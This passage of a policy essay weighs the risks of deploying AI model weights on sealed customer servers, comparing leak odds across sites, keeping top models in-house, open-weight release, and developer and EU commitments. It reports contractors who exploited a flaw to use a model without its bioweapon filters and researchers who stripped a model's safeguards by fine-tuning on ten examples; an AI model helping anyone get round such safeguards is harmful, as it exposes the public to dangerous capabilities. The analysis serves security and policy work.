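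Many sealed models would never leak, which is the obvious objection to treating their deployment as a certain release. With ten sites, a starting hazard of 1% a year at each and a *τ* of six months, the chance that the model ever leaks is only about 5%. Refusing to deploy it on those odds would deny ten customers a useful product. A thief might also keep the copy secret instead of publishing it.

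Whether a 5% chance of a leak is acceptable depends on the harm it could cause. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei worried that capable models might help people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while defences would take years to put in place. The cautious rule is right for a model that could give such help, because even a 5% chance of a leak would be hard to justify, but it is too strict for a model whose theft would mainly cost its developer money.

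### Accepting a leak that comes late

Google, Cirrascale and other sellers promise customers and developers that the hardware will protect the weights. The best argument for what they do is that a late leak would be tolerable, because the weights need protection only while the model is valuable, but the sellers don't make this argument. In the earlier example, 100 sites had a 78% chance of keeping a model secret until an open-weight model caught up.

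Gomes makes a related argument that hardware controls on AI in general should be judged by whether they make evasion much harder and more expensive. People still fit locks even though "Door locks do not prevent all burglaries". The comparison is weaker for model weights, because every sealed server holds the same weights and a thief needs to open only one. A lock that stops 99 burglars in 100 is good enough for most households, but that success rate may be too low for a developer with 100 sites.

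Experts who support the technology also consider it unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists. They ranked protecting weights with trusted hardware fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and building a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

A further objection is that a developer can correct some mistakes while it hosts a model but not after the weights have been extracted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, for unassigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

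Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The case is imperfect evidence for hosting, because the access had been open for several weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. But once Anthropic knew, it could end the access. If the contractors had copied the weights from a customer's server, the same tip would have come too late to prevent the theft.

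### Keeping the best model at home

A developer could run its most capable models on a few of its own systems and send customers older models. RAND advises keeping all copies on a limited number of systems, which supports the first half of this policy. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built centres for running trained models at RAND's highest security level. These centres would strictly separate their internal systems and use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

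Neither RAND report recommends sending older models to customers, so the full policy is also an inference. Some companies' behaviour resembles it. Google names only Flash models for its connected servers, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. But companies hold models back for many reasons, including cost and unfinished testing.

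The policy works by lowering *L*, because a stolen copy adds little harm once an equally good open-weight model is available. But the customer can also download the open-weight model, and may then see no reason to pay for a sealed server.

Some customers would still pay because they cannot or will not use some open-weight models. A thief would be willing to use the best open-weight model, which comes from a Chinese developer. If the lags of early December 2026 held, an American agency that refused to use it would wait another 84 days for an American equivalent. A developer could serve that agency during those 84 days, when a stolen copy would be worth much less to most thieves.

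However, the right delay depends on the particular danger as well as on general test scores. Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity, so a delay based on general scores would be too short for a model whose main danger is hacking. An old closed model that can help with a particular weapon is still dangerous if no open-weight model can do the same, even if the old model has become cheap. An air-gapped customer with a hard scientific problem may also need the newest model, but under this policy it could use that model only by connecting to the developer's systems.

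### Publishing the weights

A model with published weights has no secret to protect, so the number of sites no longer matters. Gomes argues for wide access on safety grounds, not only because customers benefit. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Most countries cannot train or host a leading model, so they depend on models that others have trained.
2. If developers and governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand continues.
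3. Users turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can see what they are doing.
4. Restriction may therefore reduce oversight more than it reduces risk.

Gomes supports the third step with evidence that people evade restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

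This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good, which would require comparing the harm with and without them. A company whose staff secretly use a chatbot has a data problem, which is very different from a criminal group having an unrestricted copy of Astra.

Gomes also points out that closed models can be tampered with. Researchers removed the safeguards of one of OpenAI's models through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a real risk, but a developer can inspect what customers submit or close the service. It can't do either when someone fine-tunes their own copy of the weights.

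Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and doesn't defend unconditional release. One of the paper's proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved hardware so that nobody could copy them without permission. For those models, the proposal is closer to sealed deployment than to open weights and relies on similar trusted hardware. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without such controls would stay in use for years. Anyone who extracted the weights could run them on those chips.

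In his statement, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees that open-weight models strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has an interest in this debate, but the proposed tests would apply to its own models too.

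Few developers of open-weight models do the testing that outside experts recommend. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of models released between 2025 and April 2026. The developers of only one family followed all four approaches the paper proposes, and most followed none. Developers published the other 36 families with less evidence about the risks of open release than the researchers think necessary, but this doesn't show that those models are dangerous.

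The case for publishing the weights is therefore strongest when a model has passed such tests and would do the public little harm. The developer may still prefer a sealed deployment to protect its income, but the public then has little stake in whether the weights stay secret.

### Commitments on customers' sites

Security commitments still come mainly from voluntary company policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. RAND's 2024 report explicitly includes other organisations' premises among the settings that need protection, but company policies are less clear about these premises.

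Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to document how models that needed ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter safeguards, would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The requirement covered both misuse and theft of the weights.

The standard covered threats from criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not from states that specifically targeted Anthropic. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. If that definition extends to a customer's staff, it includes the technicians who look after a sealed server. The standard would then have applied at the customer's site but not covered threats from some of the people best placed to open the server.

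Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no clause on third-party environments. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though it may change the details. A designated officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, but says it cannot commit to this alone.

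Under the new policy, developers should give a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. If taken seriously, this argument has to cover a copy stolen from anywhere, including a customer's server. But the recommended security level would be hard to meet at a customer's site, because Intel and AMD don't promise to protect servers against physical attack.

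Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, which links safeguards to a model's abilities. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* summarised its approach as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. These measures mainly control what a model does while OpenAI can supervise it. They would give little protection once a thief had copied the weights, and OpenAI could not monitor an air-gapped site as it monitors its own servers.

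Gomes explains that the EU's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sending the model to another 100 customers doesn't change how many operations its training used. The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, finalised in 2025, is voluntary, and Gomes criticises it for relying on similar thresholds.

Neither Anthropic's 2025 security standard nor its 2026 policy limits the number of sites or requires an estimate of their combined risk. If each site that met the same standard still had a 1% chance of a leak each year, a developer could document that all 100 of its sites complied and still face a 63% yearly chance of a leak. A regulator could close this gap by asking developers to report how many sites hold each dangerous model, estimate the chance of a leak across all of them, and explain how they would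 withdraw the model from every site if a shared flaw appeared.
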